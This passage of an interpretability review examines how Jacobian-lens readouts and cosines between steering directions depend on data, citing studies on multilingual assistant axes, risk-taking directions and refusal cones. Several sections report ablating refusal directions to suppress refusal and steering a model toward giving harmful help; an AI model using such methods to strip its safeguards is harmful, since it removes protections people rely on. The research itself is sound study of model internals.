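Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are far from normal. They have heavy tails, and a few values are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Even in one dimension, such a distribution can give the average derivative and the slope of the best linear prediction opposite signs. Let $f(h) = |h|$, and let $h$ be close to 1 in 90% of cases and close to −9 in the other 10%. The slope of $f$ is 1 in the common case and −1 in the rare one, so the average derivative is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. The least-squares slope is −0.8, because the rare large values dominate the fit.

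Yan and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and derive the exact gap between the two maps, which is the covariance between the output and the part of $\nabla\log p$ that a normal distribution doesn't account for. In Qwen3-8B, they find that this gap and the error from nonlinearity both shrink as the source layer approaches the output. They think this is why J-lens readouts from early layers are hard to interpret. Cancellation could also contribute, since a direction at an earlier layer passes through more layers where context can change its effect.

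Reading the averaged Jacobian as a least-squares predictor does not recover the effects that cancel. In the two-context example, if the context is independent of the activation, the best linear prediction of the second output coordinate is also zero, because the activation's effect on that coordinate is positive as often as negative and the predictor doesn't have the context as an input. The least-squares reading does let us interpret the lens's output as an approximate expectation of what the model will output. This interpretation is useful where activations are close to normal and has weaker support elsewhere.

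### A few position pairs dominate the mean

The averaged Jacobian also depends more on some of the Jacobians being averaged than on others. Yan and colleagues measured the squared size of the Jacobian for every pair of source and target positions in Qwen3-8B. A small fraction of pairs accounted for most of the total, and the concentration increased with depth. The large Jacobians were either for pairs where the target was at or near the source, or for pairs involving particular positions that influenced many later tokens or were influenced by many earlier ones.

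An unscaled mean gives large matrices more weight, just as one long vector can dominate a difference in means. The effective number of contexts is then smaller than the number of Jacobians, and effects that should cancel do so less completely. Dividing each Jacobian by its size would prevent this, but the mean would then no longer predict the expected effect, which is the property Murphy and Brostow rely on.

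Yan and colleagues instead averaged only the largest Jacobians. They counted the combinations of layer and position at which an unstated intermediate concept was among the lens's top ten words. Over six kinds of task, the average count was 18.7 for the ordinary lens and 22.1 for a lens built from the 20% of position pairs with the largest Jacobians. Keeping only 1% reduced it to 16.5. They conclude that the pairs outside the top 20% mostly add noise. The gain is modest and comes from one model, with lenses fitted on 200 examples, but it shows that the readouts depend on which Jacobians are averaged. The mean also depends on the corpus the prompts come from.

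### Reporting a cosine after averaged transport

A researcher who compares two directions through an averaged Jacobian should also report their cosine in individual contexts and the coherence of each direction. These can be estimated without computing full Jacobian matrices. In each context, $J_c v$ can be approximated by adding $\epsilon v$ to the activation, for a small number $\epsilon$, and dividing the change in the output by $\epsilon$. Doing this for both directions in a few hundred contexts gives all the figures. For J-lens vectors, the corresponding quantities are the gradients of the two tokens' scores in each context.

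The directions $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ show why both additions are necessary:

| Jacobians in the two contexts | Cosines in the contexts | Cosine after the averaged map | Context coherence of each direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{diag}(10,1)$ in both | 0.98, 0.98 | 0.98 | 1 |
| $\mathrm{diag}(1,2)$, $\mathrm{diag}(1,-2)$ | −0.6, −0.6 | 1 | 0.45 |
| $\mathrm{diag}(10,1)$, $\mathrm{diag}(1,10)$ | 0.98, −0.98 | 0 | 0.77 |

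The averaged cosine describes what happens in the contexts only in the top row. In the middle row, the per-context cosines are identical, so a reader couldn't tell from them alone that most of each response has cancelled. In the bottom row, the cosine changes from 0.98 to −0.98, but a reader who hadn't seen this would find the coherence of 0.77 reassuring.

Even when coherence is high, the cosine between two directions' responses in a given context can differ considerably from the cosine between their mean responses. At a coherence of 0.95, a typical response is about 18 degrees from the mean. If two directions have this coherence and their mean responses are perpendicular, the cosine between their responses in a typical context could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.6. At a coherence of 0.99, the range narrows to about ±0.28.

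A low coherence should be compared with the same baseline as $R$, which is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ independent contexts, or 0.03 for 1,000. The baseline is higher if many of the contexts are positions in the same text. When a direction's coherence is close to this baseline, its averaged response consists mostly of chance imbalances in the sample. The averaged responses of two such directions can have a high cosine because both contain the same imbalances. Averaging one direction's responses over half of the contexts and the other's over the rest removes this artefact.

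## How much does the choice of data change the cosine?

Suppose a researcher computes two concept directions as differences in means, carries them to another layer with an averaged Jacobian and compares them there. The result is

$$\cos(\bar{J}v_1, \bar{J}v_2), \qquad v_k = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{property } k] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{contrast class } k].$$

Data enters this formula in two places. One set of texts determines the class means, and a second determines $\bar{J}$. Each involves several choices:

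| Choice | Where it enters | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Both class means | Topics and wording that don't cancel in the subtraction |
| Contrast class | The mean that the researcher subtracts | What the direction distinguishes the concept from |
| Token positions | The activations in each mean | Whether the direction reflects the prompt or the coming reply |
| Chat template (the markers around each turn) | Every activation | Whether the model treats the text as a request or as a document |
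| Language | Every activation, and $\bar{J}$ through its corpus | Which version of the concept the direction captures |
| Corpus for the averaged Jacobian | $\bar{J}$ | Which effects cancel |
| Window of later positions | $\bar{J}$ | The balance between brief and lasting effects |
| Weighting of long texts | The class means and $\bar{J}$ | Which texts dominate the averages |

The texts used to find the directions can also differ from those used to compute the Jacobian lens. Directions for refusal or test awareness usually come from chat prompts, while the standard corpus for the lens resembles pretraining text. The lens's map is then averaged over contexts quite unlike the ones that produced the directions.

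### Changing the mix of contexts

In the earlier example, the Jacobian is $\mathrm{diag}(1,2)$ in one context and $\mathrm{diag}(1,-2)$ in the other, and the directions $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ have a cosine of −0.6 in each. Averaging the two contexts equally raised it to 1. Now let context 1 make up a share $p$ of the corpus:

$$\bar{J} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & s\end{pmatrix}, \quad s = 2p - 2(1-p) = 4p - 2, \qquad \cos = \frac{1 - s^2}{1 + s^2}.$$

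| Share $p$ of context 1 | Cosine after the averaged map | Context coherence of each direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | −0.44 | 0.84 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 1 |

A researcher could report that the directions are identical, perpendicular or partly opposed, depending on the corpus, even though the model's weights and the cosine in each of the two contexts stay the same.

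A small corpus can cause the same problem by chance. In a sample of ten prompts from an even mix, at least seven come from the same context about a third of the time, and the cosine is then 0.22 or lower instead of 1. With 1,000 prompts, the cosine stays above 0.96 in about 95% of samples. More prompts make the cosine more precise for a given mix, but they don't determine which mix is right.

The window of later positions has a similar effect. In the theory of Ostrow and colleagues, averaging over the next $H$ tokens favours effects that persist. An effect that changes by a factor $g$ with each token gets the weight

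$$f_H = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{\tau=1}^{H} g^\tau.$$

Suppose an effect along the first axis persists ($g = 1$) and one along the second fades ($g = 0.8$). Two tokens with unembedding vectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ then have the J-lens vectors $(1, f_H)$ and $(1, -f_H)$, where $f_H$ is the weight of the fading effect. Their cosine is 0.22 for a window of one token, 0.77 for ten and 0.997 for a hundred. It rises because a longer window shrinks the second component, where the tokens differ, and not because anything cancels between contexts.

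Text length matters too, because Gurnee and colleagues' published code sums over later positions instead of averaging over them. A 128-token prompt contributes an average of 64.5 terms per source position, and a 64-token prompt contributes 32.5. If all these terms were similar, the longer prompt would count about twice as much, and same-position effects would make up 1.6% of its total instead of 3.1%. Gurnee and colleagues use sequences of one length, so every prompt contributes the same number of terms, but the chosen length still affects the result. In a difference in means, a 500-token reply gets ten times the weight of a 50-token reply if all tokens are pooled, but the same weight if each reply is averaged first.

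### Robustness checks on the Jacobian lens

In an appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues test many of these choices on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using two measures. For the readout measure, they use six kinds of prompt that require an unstated intermediate concept, and compute the fraction of concepts that appear among the lens's top $k$ words at any layer. They combine the fractions for a range of $k$ into a score, which is 1 if the lens always ranks the concept first. For the causal measure, they remove the concept's J-lens vector from the activations and record how much the model's output probabilities change.

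They varied three parts of the recipe:

- **What to differentiate.** The default lens for this model ends at the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes made the readouts noisier. Variants hold the attention patterns fixed, count only a position's effect on itself, or count only its effect on later positions.
- **How to average.** They compared the mean with the median, and also considered leaving out outlying positions and prompts.
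- **Which data to use.** They varied the number of prompts from 1 to 1,000, restricted the corpus, and left out the first several tokens or any position followed by a token that isn't a letter or number.

Five recipes, each tested with both the mean and the median, had fairly similar scores. Ending at the second-to-last layer and taking the mean revealed slightly more intermediate concepts, and holding attention fixed sometimes increased the causal effect. The J-lens outperformed the logit lens and the tuned lens with only ten prompts, and more prompts improved it modestly. Changing the corpus or the choice of positions did not improve the lens meaningfully.

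These checks support the lens as a tool for finding concepts, but they don't test cosines. Suppose using a different corpus adds the vector $(2,0)$ to every token's J-lens vector. Like a shift of every unembedding vector, this leaves the ranking of words unchanged. But the J-lens vectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ become $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, which raises their cosine from 0 to 0.8. Removing a J-lens vector is more sensitive to such a shift, but it measures the size of one vector's effect rather than the angle between two vectors.

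Gurnee and colleagues also define a distance between two sets of J-lens vectors. Two sets are close if sparse combinations of their vectors approximate the model's activations about equally well, even if they share no vectors. Someone could use this distance to compare lenses from different corpora, but a small value wouldn't guarantee that the cosine between two particular tokens' vectors had stayed the same.

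Work on open models suggests that the lens doesn't need the original corpus. Murphy and Brostow fitted their language-model lenses on only 256 passages of 128 tokens each from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and used 128 passages for the largest models. The vectors from these lenses still steered nearly all their language models reliably. But because they fitted every lens on Wikipedia text, some of the geometric agreement between models could reflect what Wikipedia contexts have in common. Repeating the comparison with a second corpus would measure that contribution.

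Murphy and Brostow test how a change of data affects the geometry of J-lens vectors in video classifiers, where each vector stands for an action instead of a word. In late layers, the CKA was at least 0.97 both between lenses from two halves of the data and between lenses from intact clips and from the same clips with their frames shuffled. This is good evidence of stability, but shuffling barely affected how accurately the models recognised the actions, so they make little use of frame order. The cosines could be less stable when new data changes a model's behaviour. Individual cosines can also change even when the CKA is high, because it summarises the similarities among all the actions at once.

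### The same direction in other datasets and prompts

Concern about data dependence predates the Jacobian lens. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) interpreted neurons and other directions in the language model BERT by looking at the sentences that activated them most. For the same direction, the top sentences from one dataset could suggest a single, simple concept, while those from another dataset suggested a different one. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed this illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activation space and partly to common text collections containing only narrow slices of possible English sentences. They recommended testing any interpretation on several datasets.

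In that study, the vector stayed fixed while its label changed. The cosine between two such directions could be perfectly reproducible even if it was wrong to call them "the direction for X" and "the direction for Y".

In *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of a fixed steering vector as a slope, the change in the model's preference per unit of steering strength. They found that the vectors often kept working when the prompt changed, but that for several concepts they generalised poorly under reasonable changes.

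Later work suggests that a single number of this kind can mislead. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, took steering vectors from single-turn chat and measured their effect at many strengths, both in chat and when the same models worked as agents in a loop with tools and format instructions. As the strength rose, the ratio of the agent effect to the chat effect went from 0.07 to 1.11 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.88 to 0.59 in one test on OLMo-2-7B. In all five cases that met the paper's criteria for this comparison, the vector had a larger effect in the agent setting than in chat at one strength and a smaller effect at another.

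The strength needed for half the maximum effect also changed. Gemma-3-12B needed only 62% as much in the agent setting as in chat, while Llama-3.1-8B needed 21% more. Pinto, the sole author, tested six models and excluded one large shift because the model's output had become incoherent. Each test used the same vector in both settings, so the cosine between the "chat" and "agent" versions was 1 by construction and couldn't have revealed any of these differences.

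### An assistant persona in 31 languages

Yoo and colleagues changed the language of the data and extracted a new direction for each language. They used 30 roles, such as biologist, hacker and shaman, and 50 questions. A language model translated both into 30 languages, and Qwen3-32B answered the questions once in its default state and once in each role. Another model scored how fully each reply played its role, and they used only replies with the top score for the role-playing side of the Assistant Axis.

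The average cosine between the English axis and the others was 0.743. It was higher for languages with a larger share of pages in Common Crawl, a large archive of the web (rank correlation 0.774). Swahili had the lowest cosine with English, 0.378, and noise explains little of the difference between the two axes. Two independent Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886, against 0.969 for two English runs, and correcting for the noise in both languages raises the Swahili-English cosine only to about 0.41. However, no native speaker checked the translations, and if the repeated runs used the same ones, this correction would miss the effect of translation errors.

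English is also a slightly unrepresentative reference. Excluding Chinese, which differs from all the others, the remaining 29 languages had an average cosine of 0.785 with one another and about 0.75 with English.

Yoo and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- **The role-play filter.** In low-resource languages, only 38% of replies fully played their role, compared with 82% in high-resource ones. Using all replies left the correlation with web share at 0.774. This control has its own weakness, since most of the added low-resource replies were poor examples of role-play, but the two analyses agree.
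- **Tokenisation.** The model splits rarer languages into more tokens, which could affect averages over tokens. In a joint regression, web share still predicted the cosine, but so did the number of tokens per character. Tokenisation may therefore account for part of the effect.
- **Similarity to English.** A measure of vocabulary distance no longer predicted the cosine significantly once web share was in the regression.
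- **The model.** The correlation with web share also appeared in Gemma 2 27B (0.834) and, more weakly, in Llama 3.3 70B (0.482).

The most informative control changed the extraction method. The alternative method contrasts the assistant with five roles from the far end of the Assistant Axis and calls the result a persona vector. The average cosines were:

| Languages | Axis with English axis | Persona vector with English persona vector | Axis with persona vector, same language |
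|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 0.846 | 0.918 | 0.771 |
| Medium-resource | 0.777 | 0.860 | 0.737 |
| Low-resource | 0.577 | 0.713 | 0.596 |

Both methods order the three groups the same way, which strongly supports the link between web share and alignment. The individual values are less stable. For high-resource languages, changing only the method altered the direction more than changing only the language. For example, the Spanish axis has a cosine of 0.911 with the English axis, while the English persona vector has a cosine of 0.831 with the published English axis. It would therefore be hard to argue from 0.911 alone that Spanish has a different assistant persona.

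The differences between languages had a small effect on steering. Yoo and colleagues combined harmful requests in nine languages with a prompt to play an amoral character. Without steering, the model gave clearly harmful help in 51.1% of cases. Steering away from the assistant increased this rate, by 2.1 percentage points more with the language's own axis than with the English one. Steering towards the assistant reduced harmful help with either axis, and the own-language axis did significantly better at only one steering strength. The language of the data therefore affects behaviour, but far less than one might expect from a drop in cosine from 0.97 to 0.6.

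### An arbitrary choice or a finding?

It is an error to present a cosine as a fact about the model when an equally reasonable choice of data would have given a different value. But dependence on data is a finding if the claim is about that choice and the model really does treat the contexts differently. Yoo and colleagues make a claim about languages, so it should hold when the translation system, the judge, the sample of roles or the extraction method changes.

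A sensitivity analysis can separate the two cases. The researcher first writes down the claim and notes which choices it specifies and which it leaves open. For each open choice, the researcher picks a few reasonable alternatives before seeing any results, then recomputes the directions and the averaged Jacobian with each. Repeating the computation on fresh samples, with every choice held fixed, shows how much of the variation is noise.

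Suppose someone compares the cosine between a harm direction and a refusal direction in two languages, using three translation systems:

| | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result A, first language | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Result A, second language | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Result B, first language | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Result B, second language | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

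In result A, the languages differ by 0.28 on average, while the systems differ by at most 0.07 within a language, so the difference between languages is a plausible finding. In result B, a researcher who had used only the first system would have reported a difference of the same size, but it has the opposite sign in the second system.

For an averaged Jacobian, the analysis should also vary the mix of contexts and compare the resulting cosine with the cosine in each context. In the mixture example, the cosine is −0.6 in both contexts, so the cosine under the averaged Jacobian changes with $p$ only because of the mixing, and −0.6 is the value to report. With $\mathrm{diag}(10,1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(1,10)$, the cosine under the averaged Jacobian goes from −0.98 at $p = 0$ to 0.98 at $p = 1$ because the two contexts have different cosines, and the analysis should report that difference.

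The intended use sometimes determines which data to average over. Someone who plans to add one fixed vector to all of a product's traffic should average the Jacobian over a sample of that traffic. A corpus that resembles pretraining text is no more neutral than this sample, because it represents a different population of contexts.

Eight choices with three options each give 6,561 combinations, too many to run in most studies. Changing one choice at a time takes fewer runs but misses interactions, so it helps to also test a random sample of combinations. Pinto's paper tests 56 combinations of analysis choices for the shift between chat and agent settings. In every case that met his criteria, at least 93% of the combinations agreed on the sign of the shift. The size of the shift varied by up to a factor of three depending on the type of curve he fitted, so he limits his claim to the sign.

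## Do directions at a small angle have the same effect?

Yoo and colleagues' steering experiment shows that two directions can be at a large angle to each other and still steer a model almost equally well. It is also possible for two directions at a small angle to have opposite effects, with one raising an output and the other lowering it. Both cases follow from the angle each direction makes with the gradient of the output.

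### A bound on the effect

Let $g$ be the gradient, with respect to the activation, of some output such as one token's score or the difference between two answers' scores. Adding a short vector of length $\epsilon$ along a unit direction $v$ changes the output by about $\epsilon\,\|g\|\cos(v, g)$. For steps of equal length, the effect therefore depends only on the cosine between $v$ and $g$.

Suppose $v_1$ has cosine $a$ with $g$ and cosine $c$ with $v_2$. Split $v_2$ into a part along $v_1$ and a part along a unit vector $q$ perpendicular to $v_1$:

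$$v_2 = c\,v_1 + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;q, \qquad \cos(v_2, g) = ac + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,\cos(q, g).$$

The component of $g$ along $v_1$ takes up a share $a^2$ of its squared length, so the cosine between $q$ and $g$ is at most $\sqrt{1-a^2}$ in size. This gives

$$ac - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-c^2)} \;\le\; \cos(v_2, g) \;\le\; ac + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-c^2)}.$$

| Cosine of $v_1$ with the gradient | Cosine of $v_1$ with $v_2$ | Possible cosines of $v_2$ with the gradient |
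|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.34 to 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | −0.04 to 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.07 to 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.62 to 1 |

In the top row, $v_2$ could have five times the effect of $v_1$, or more than three times its effect with the opposite sign. For example, if $g = (1, 0)$, the directions $(0.1, 0.995)$ and $(-0.34, 0.94)$ have a cosine of 0.90, but the first raises the output and the second lowers it. When $a$ and $c$ are positive, the two effects are guaranteed to have the same sign only if $a^2 + c^2 > 1$, meaning that the angles with cosines $a$ and $c$ add up to less than 90 degrees. If $a = 0.1$, $c$ must be above 0.995.

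The extremes occur only when the part of $v_2$ that $v_1$ lacks lies along the gradient. If $q$ points in a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, its cosine with $g$ has a standard deviation of about 0.016. With $a = 0.1$ and $c = 0.9$, the cosine of $v_2$ with $g$ is 0.09 ± 0.007, so $v_2$ has about 90% of the effect of $v_1$. But the difference between two concept directions is rarely random. If one comes from harmful requests and the other from requests that the model refuses, they may differ in the part that affects refusal.

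That difference is also longer than a cosine of 0.9 suggests. Two unit vectors with cosine $c$ differ by a vector of length $\sqrt{2(1-c)}$, which is 0.45 for $c = 0.9$ and still 0.14 for $c = 0.99$.

### Perpendicular directions with equal effects

If an output is linear with gradient $g = (1, 1)$, unit steps along the perpendicular directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both raise it by 1. At most $1/a^2$ mutually orthogonal directions can each have cosine $a$ with $g$, and so the same effect per unit step, because their squared cosines with $g$ add up to at most 1. For $a = 0.1$, the limit is 100.

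In 2024, a post on the forum LessWrong reported more than 800 mutually orthogonal steering vectors that each made a language model write code. To first order, 800 such vectors could affect one output equally only if each had a cosine of at most 0.035 with that output's gradient. Each would then need to be at least 28 times as long as a vector along the gradient to have the same predicted effect. This is possible because steering vectors are often long, but the first-order prediction may not hold for such large steps.

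### Seven kinds of prompt

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared steering vectors for the same behaviour built from different types of prompt. They used the same model and 36 behaviours as Braun's thesis. The seven prompt types varied in whether the answer was already filled in, whether an instruction came first and whether the prompt included five worked examples. For each prompt type and dataset, they averaged the activation differences from 250 examples at layer 13. They then added the resulting vector to the model's activations on 500 new questions and measured how much this raised the score of the answer showing the behaviour relative to the other answer.

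Vectors from the same examples but different prompt types had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Averaged over the datasets, the vectors from every prompt type still moved the answers the intended way, and no type was clearly better than the rest. Noise can't explain the low cosines, because vectors from repeated samples of 200 to 500 examples with one prompt type had cosines above 0.99 with each other.

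Two directions with a cosine of 0.07 can both have strong, equal effects. If the cosine between two directions is $c$, both can have a cosine of up to $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$ with the gradient, which is 0.73 for $c = 0.07$. Braun and colleagues also added the vectors at their full lengths, so a longer vector could make up for a lower cosine with the gradient.

Even one fixed vector had opposite effects on different questions. Steering made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. The gradient differs between questions, so a vector can have a positive cosine with one gradient and a negative cosine with another. A cosine of 1 between two steering directions therefore guarantees the same effect only on the same input.

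Braun and colleagues found that a different cosine, between the individual activation differences and the steering vector, did predict steering success. Steering effects were larger and reversals fewer in datasets where this cosine was higher. In those datasets, examples with and without the behaviour also separated more cleanly along the vector. Braun and colleagues tested this with only one of the seven prompt types.

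### Correlations within and between tasks

The link between alignment and steering in the work of Braun and colleagues is a correlation across datasets. A correlation of this kind doesn't show which of two directions for the same task will work better, and within each task the relationship can even be reversed. Suppose a researcher compares six candidate directions with reference directions for two tasks, and measures how much of each reference's effect the candidate reproduces:

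| Task | Cosine with the reference | Share of the effect reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 |
| B | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 |

The correlation between cosine and transfer is 0.89 across all six directions but −1 within each task, so a researcher who chose the direction with the highest cosine for a task would choose the one that transfers worst. The pooled correlation is high only because task B has both higher cosines and better transfer, which would happen if its directions were easier to estimate or its behaviour were easier to steer.

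The task often explains much of the variation in steering success. Braun and colleagues found that success depended mainly on the dataset, and that different prompt types did well or badly on the same datasets. Anyone using cosines to choose among directions for one task should therefore compute the correlation between cosine and steering success within each task.

### Can behaviour identify a steering vector?

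If very different vectors steer equally well, successful steering can't show that any one of them is the direction that represents the concept. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a formal version of this argument. Let $J$ be the Jacobian from the steered layer to the token scores, and suppose that $Jv_0 = 0$ for some direction $v_0$. Then for any number $\beta$,

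$$J(v + \beta v_0) = Jv.$$

To first order, $v$ and $v + \beta v_0$ have the same effect on every token's score. If $v$ and $v_0$ are perpendicular unit vectors, the cosine similarity between $v$ and $v + \beta v_0$ is $1/\sqrt{1+\beta^2}$, which approaches zero as $\beta$ grows.

This holds on every prompt only if the same $v_0$ has no effect in any context. A single input usually has at least one direction with no effect, because stretching the final activation doesn't change the scores after normalisation, but that direction differs between inputs. The argument is more plausible in an approximate form, where many directions have a weak effect in most contexts.

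Venkatesh and Kurapath used activations from 200 prompts to estimate how many directions have no effect on the output. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the activations varied noticeably along only 59 of 4,096 dimensions, and they treat the rest as having no effect. However, activations from 200 prompts can vary along at most 199 dimensions, so at least 95% of the dimensions would look unused in any model of this width. Ostrow and colleagues' two-dimensional model also shows that pushing activations along a direction can have a large effect even if they hardly vary along it. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not directly verify that low-variance directions have no effect.

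Their own measurements of token scores suggest that most orthogonal directions do have an effect. They steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B towards five traits, such as formality and politeness, then added a random perpendicular vector of the same length. The random vector moved the token scores 0.54 to 1.05 times as far as the steering vector had.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise another ratio, the change from adding the orthogonal vector divided by the change from replacing the steering vector with a random one. Its values range from 0.47 to 0.73. But replacing a vector means subtracting one and adding another, which is a step about $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as adding one vector. If all vectors of this length moved the scores equally far in unrelated ways, the ratio would be $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. The five values for Qwen are between 0.67 and 0.73, so in that model the orthogonal vectors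 disturbed the output about as much as any others.

The measured traits changed much less than the token scores. Venkatesh and Kurapath used classifiers to rate the generated text and reported Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. With ten random orthogonal additions per trait, the average $d$ was 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Values below 0.2 are conventionally considered negligible. The additions had length 1, but the formula for the steering vector doesn't normalise it, so they may have been much shorter than the steering vector. In a further test with three sets of prompts, $d$ reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to greater variance in the classifiers' ratings, but greater variance would make $d$ smaller for a given difference in averages.

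They also compared each difference in means with the first principal component of the same activations. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, and $d$ was about 0.25 or less. The −0.54, for sentiment in Llama, corresponds to an angle of 123 degrees, which they describe as nearly opposite. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the same axis could equally have given 0.54. The $d$ between two kinds of steered text would also be small if neither vector changed the text, and these effect sizes don't include a comparison with unsteered text.

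The main conclusion holds despite these problems because it doesn't require directions with no effect at all. A test that measures one output determines, at first order, only the dot product $v \cdot g$. That is one condition on a vector with 4,096 entries, and every vector with the same dot product passes the test. Measuring ten outputs gives at most ten conditions. Two vectors that both make text more formal can therefore have very different side effects, as the large shifts in the token scores suggest.

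### Self-reported and actual risk-taking

Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether directions with low cosine similarity have separate effects. They used nine methods to build directions for risk-taking in each of four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The methods fall into four families. The first contrasts instructions to take or avoid risks in a particular game, and the second contrasts the model's own cautious and bold choices. The third uses descriptions of risk-loving people, and the fourth uses general personality profiles that never mention risk.

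Kocielnik and colleagues added each direction while the model played two games, one with cards and one with balloons, and while it answered two psychological questionnaires. They subtracted the result with the direction's sign reversed from the original result, then divided by the standard deviation of the same quantity for random directions. The medians were:

| Source of the direction | Effect on choices in the games | Effect on self-reported risk-taking |
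|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 6.9 and 33.4 (two questionnaires) |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-loving people | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Effects above 3.5 counted as real. By that standard, personality profiles and descriptions of risk-loving people changed only what the models said about themselves, while directions from the models' own choices changed only what the models did.

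Directions that changed models' choices had low cosines with those that changed their self-reports. To test whether the small overlap mattered, Kocielnik and colleagues removed from each vector everything it shared with the other group and steered again. The vectors from task instructions kept 97% of their effect on choices, and those from the models' own choices kept 92%. The effect of the task-instruction vectors on self-reports was 102% of its original size.

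Low cosines alone would not guarantee this result. If a unit vector has a cosine of 0.1 with the gradient, a component of length 0.1 can account for its whole effect. Removing that component would leave a vector that has a cosine of 0.995 with the original but no first-order effect. The experiment rules out this possibility for risk-taking.

The results were different when they removed directions from the model's activations at every layer and token position, instead of from the steering vector. In this comparison they removed the other families that moved the same output:

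| Source of the direction | Output | Effect kept, removing from the vector | Effect kept, removing from the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | Choices | 92% | 61% |
| The model's own choices | Choices | 92% | 40% |
| Descriptions of risk-loving people | Self-report | 72% | 38% |
| Personality profiles | Self-report | 76% | 32% |

For choices, the families are nearly separate where they enter the model, but their effects partly depend on the same directions later in the model. This dependence may be unrelated to risk. In a further test on self-reports, Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve directions from the activations, for features such as wording, quantities and answer format. This eliminated the steering effect, while removing twelve random directions left 99% of it. But removing the feature directions also changed the model's answers when no steering was applied,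 so it may simply have disrupted how the model produces an answer.

Subtracting the same twelve directions from the steering vectors left the ones from task instructions with only 32% of their effect on choices, mostly because that effect had come from cues about quantity. An instruction to flip as many cards as possible, for example, is about large numbers as well as risk.

Kocielnik and colleagues mixed one direction that moves choices with one that moves self-reports. When both pointed towards more risk, choices and self-reports moved together in 91% of cases. Reversing the self-report direction made them move in opposite directions in 77% of cases, up from 8.5%. This is roughly what would happen if the two effects added up.

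Where the reversal failed, the direction for choices often moved self-reports too. Each additional standard deviation of this side effect lowered the rate of opposite movement by 3.8 percentage points. Removing the geometric overlap between the two directions beforehand made little difference, so the measured side effect predicted the interaction better than the overlap did.

### Ablating orthogonal refusal directions

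Ablation removes the component of the activation $h$ along a unit direction $r$. To first order, it changes the output by

$$-(r \cdot h)(r \cdot g).$$

Two directions can have the same steering effect but different ablation effects, because the effect of ablating $r$ depends on how much of $r$ the activation contains as well as on the gradient. Suppose the activation is $h = (5, 0)$ and the output has a constant gradient $g = (1, 1)$. Adding a unit step along either $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$ raises the output by 1. Ablating $(1, 0)$ lowers the output by 5, but ablating $(0, 1)$ does nothing because the activation has no component along it.

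If $r$ and $v$ are perpendicular, ablating $v$ leaves the component along $r$ unchanged at that layer. But later layers compute their additions from the altered activation, and those additions can contain more or less of $r$ than before. Perpendicularity therefore doesn't establish that the two directions are causally independent, though researchers sometimes take it as a sign that they are.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) computed the usual difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless prompts, then used gradient descent to find a second direction that also controls refusal but is perpendicular to the first. On 128 harmful prompts, they measured the cosine between the activation and each direction at every layer, with and without ablating the other direction. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating either direction weakened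 the activation's alignment with the other in later layers, even though the cosine between the two directions was 0.

Wollschläger and colleagues propose a stricter criterion called representational independence. Two directions satisfy it if ablating either one leaves the cosine between the activation and the other unchanged at every layer. They added a penalty for such changes to the training and found several directions that still affected refusal but barely affected one another. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together suppressed refusal more often, and ablating four or more had a larger effect than ablating the difference in means. Ablating several differences in means from different layers brought no such gain.

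These results are better evidence of separate contributions than perpendicularity is, but they are still limited. Wollschläger and colleagues trained all the directions to produce the same target replies and applied the penalty only at the last token of the prompt. Two directions could pass the test at that token and still interact at other positions.

Wollschläger and colleagues also looked for regions of directions that control refusal. In every model they tested, they found sets of up to five mutually perpendicular directions whose combinations with nonnegative weights also control refusal. They call the region formed by these combinations a cone.

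The first-order account predicts a cone of effective directions for steering with small steps. If every $r_i$ has a positive dot product with the gradient, so does any sum of them with nonnegative weights that are not all zero. If $n$ perpendicular directions each have cosine $a$ with the gradient, their normalised sum has cosine $a\sqrt{n}$, so the middle of the cone should have a stronger effect than its edges. For example, the normalised sum of five such directions with $a = 0.3$ has cosine 0.67. Wollschläger and colleagues report a similar pattern for ablation, with directions at the edges tending to lose their effect first.

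### Shared directions in misaligned models

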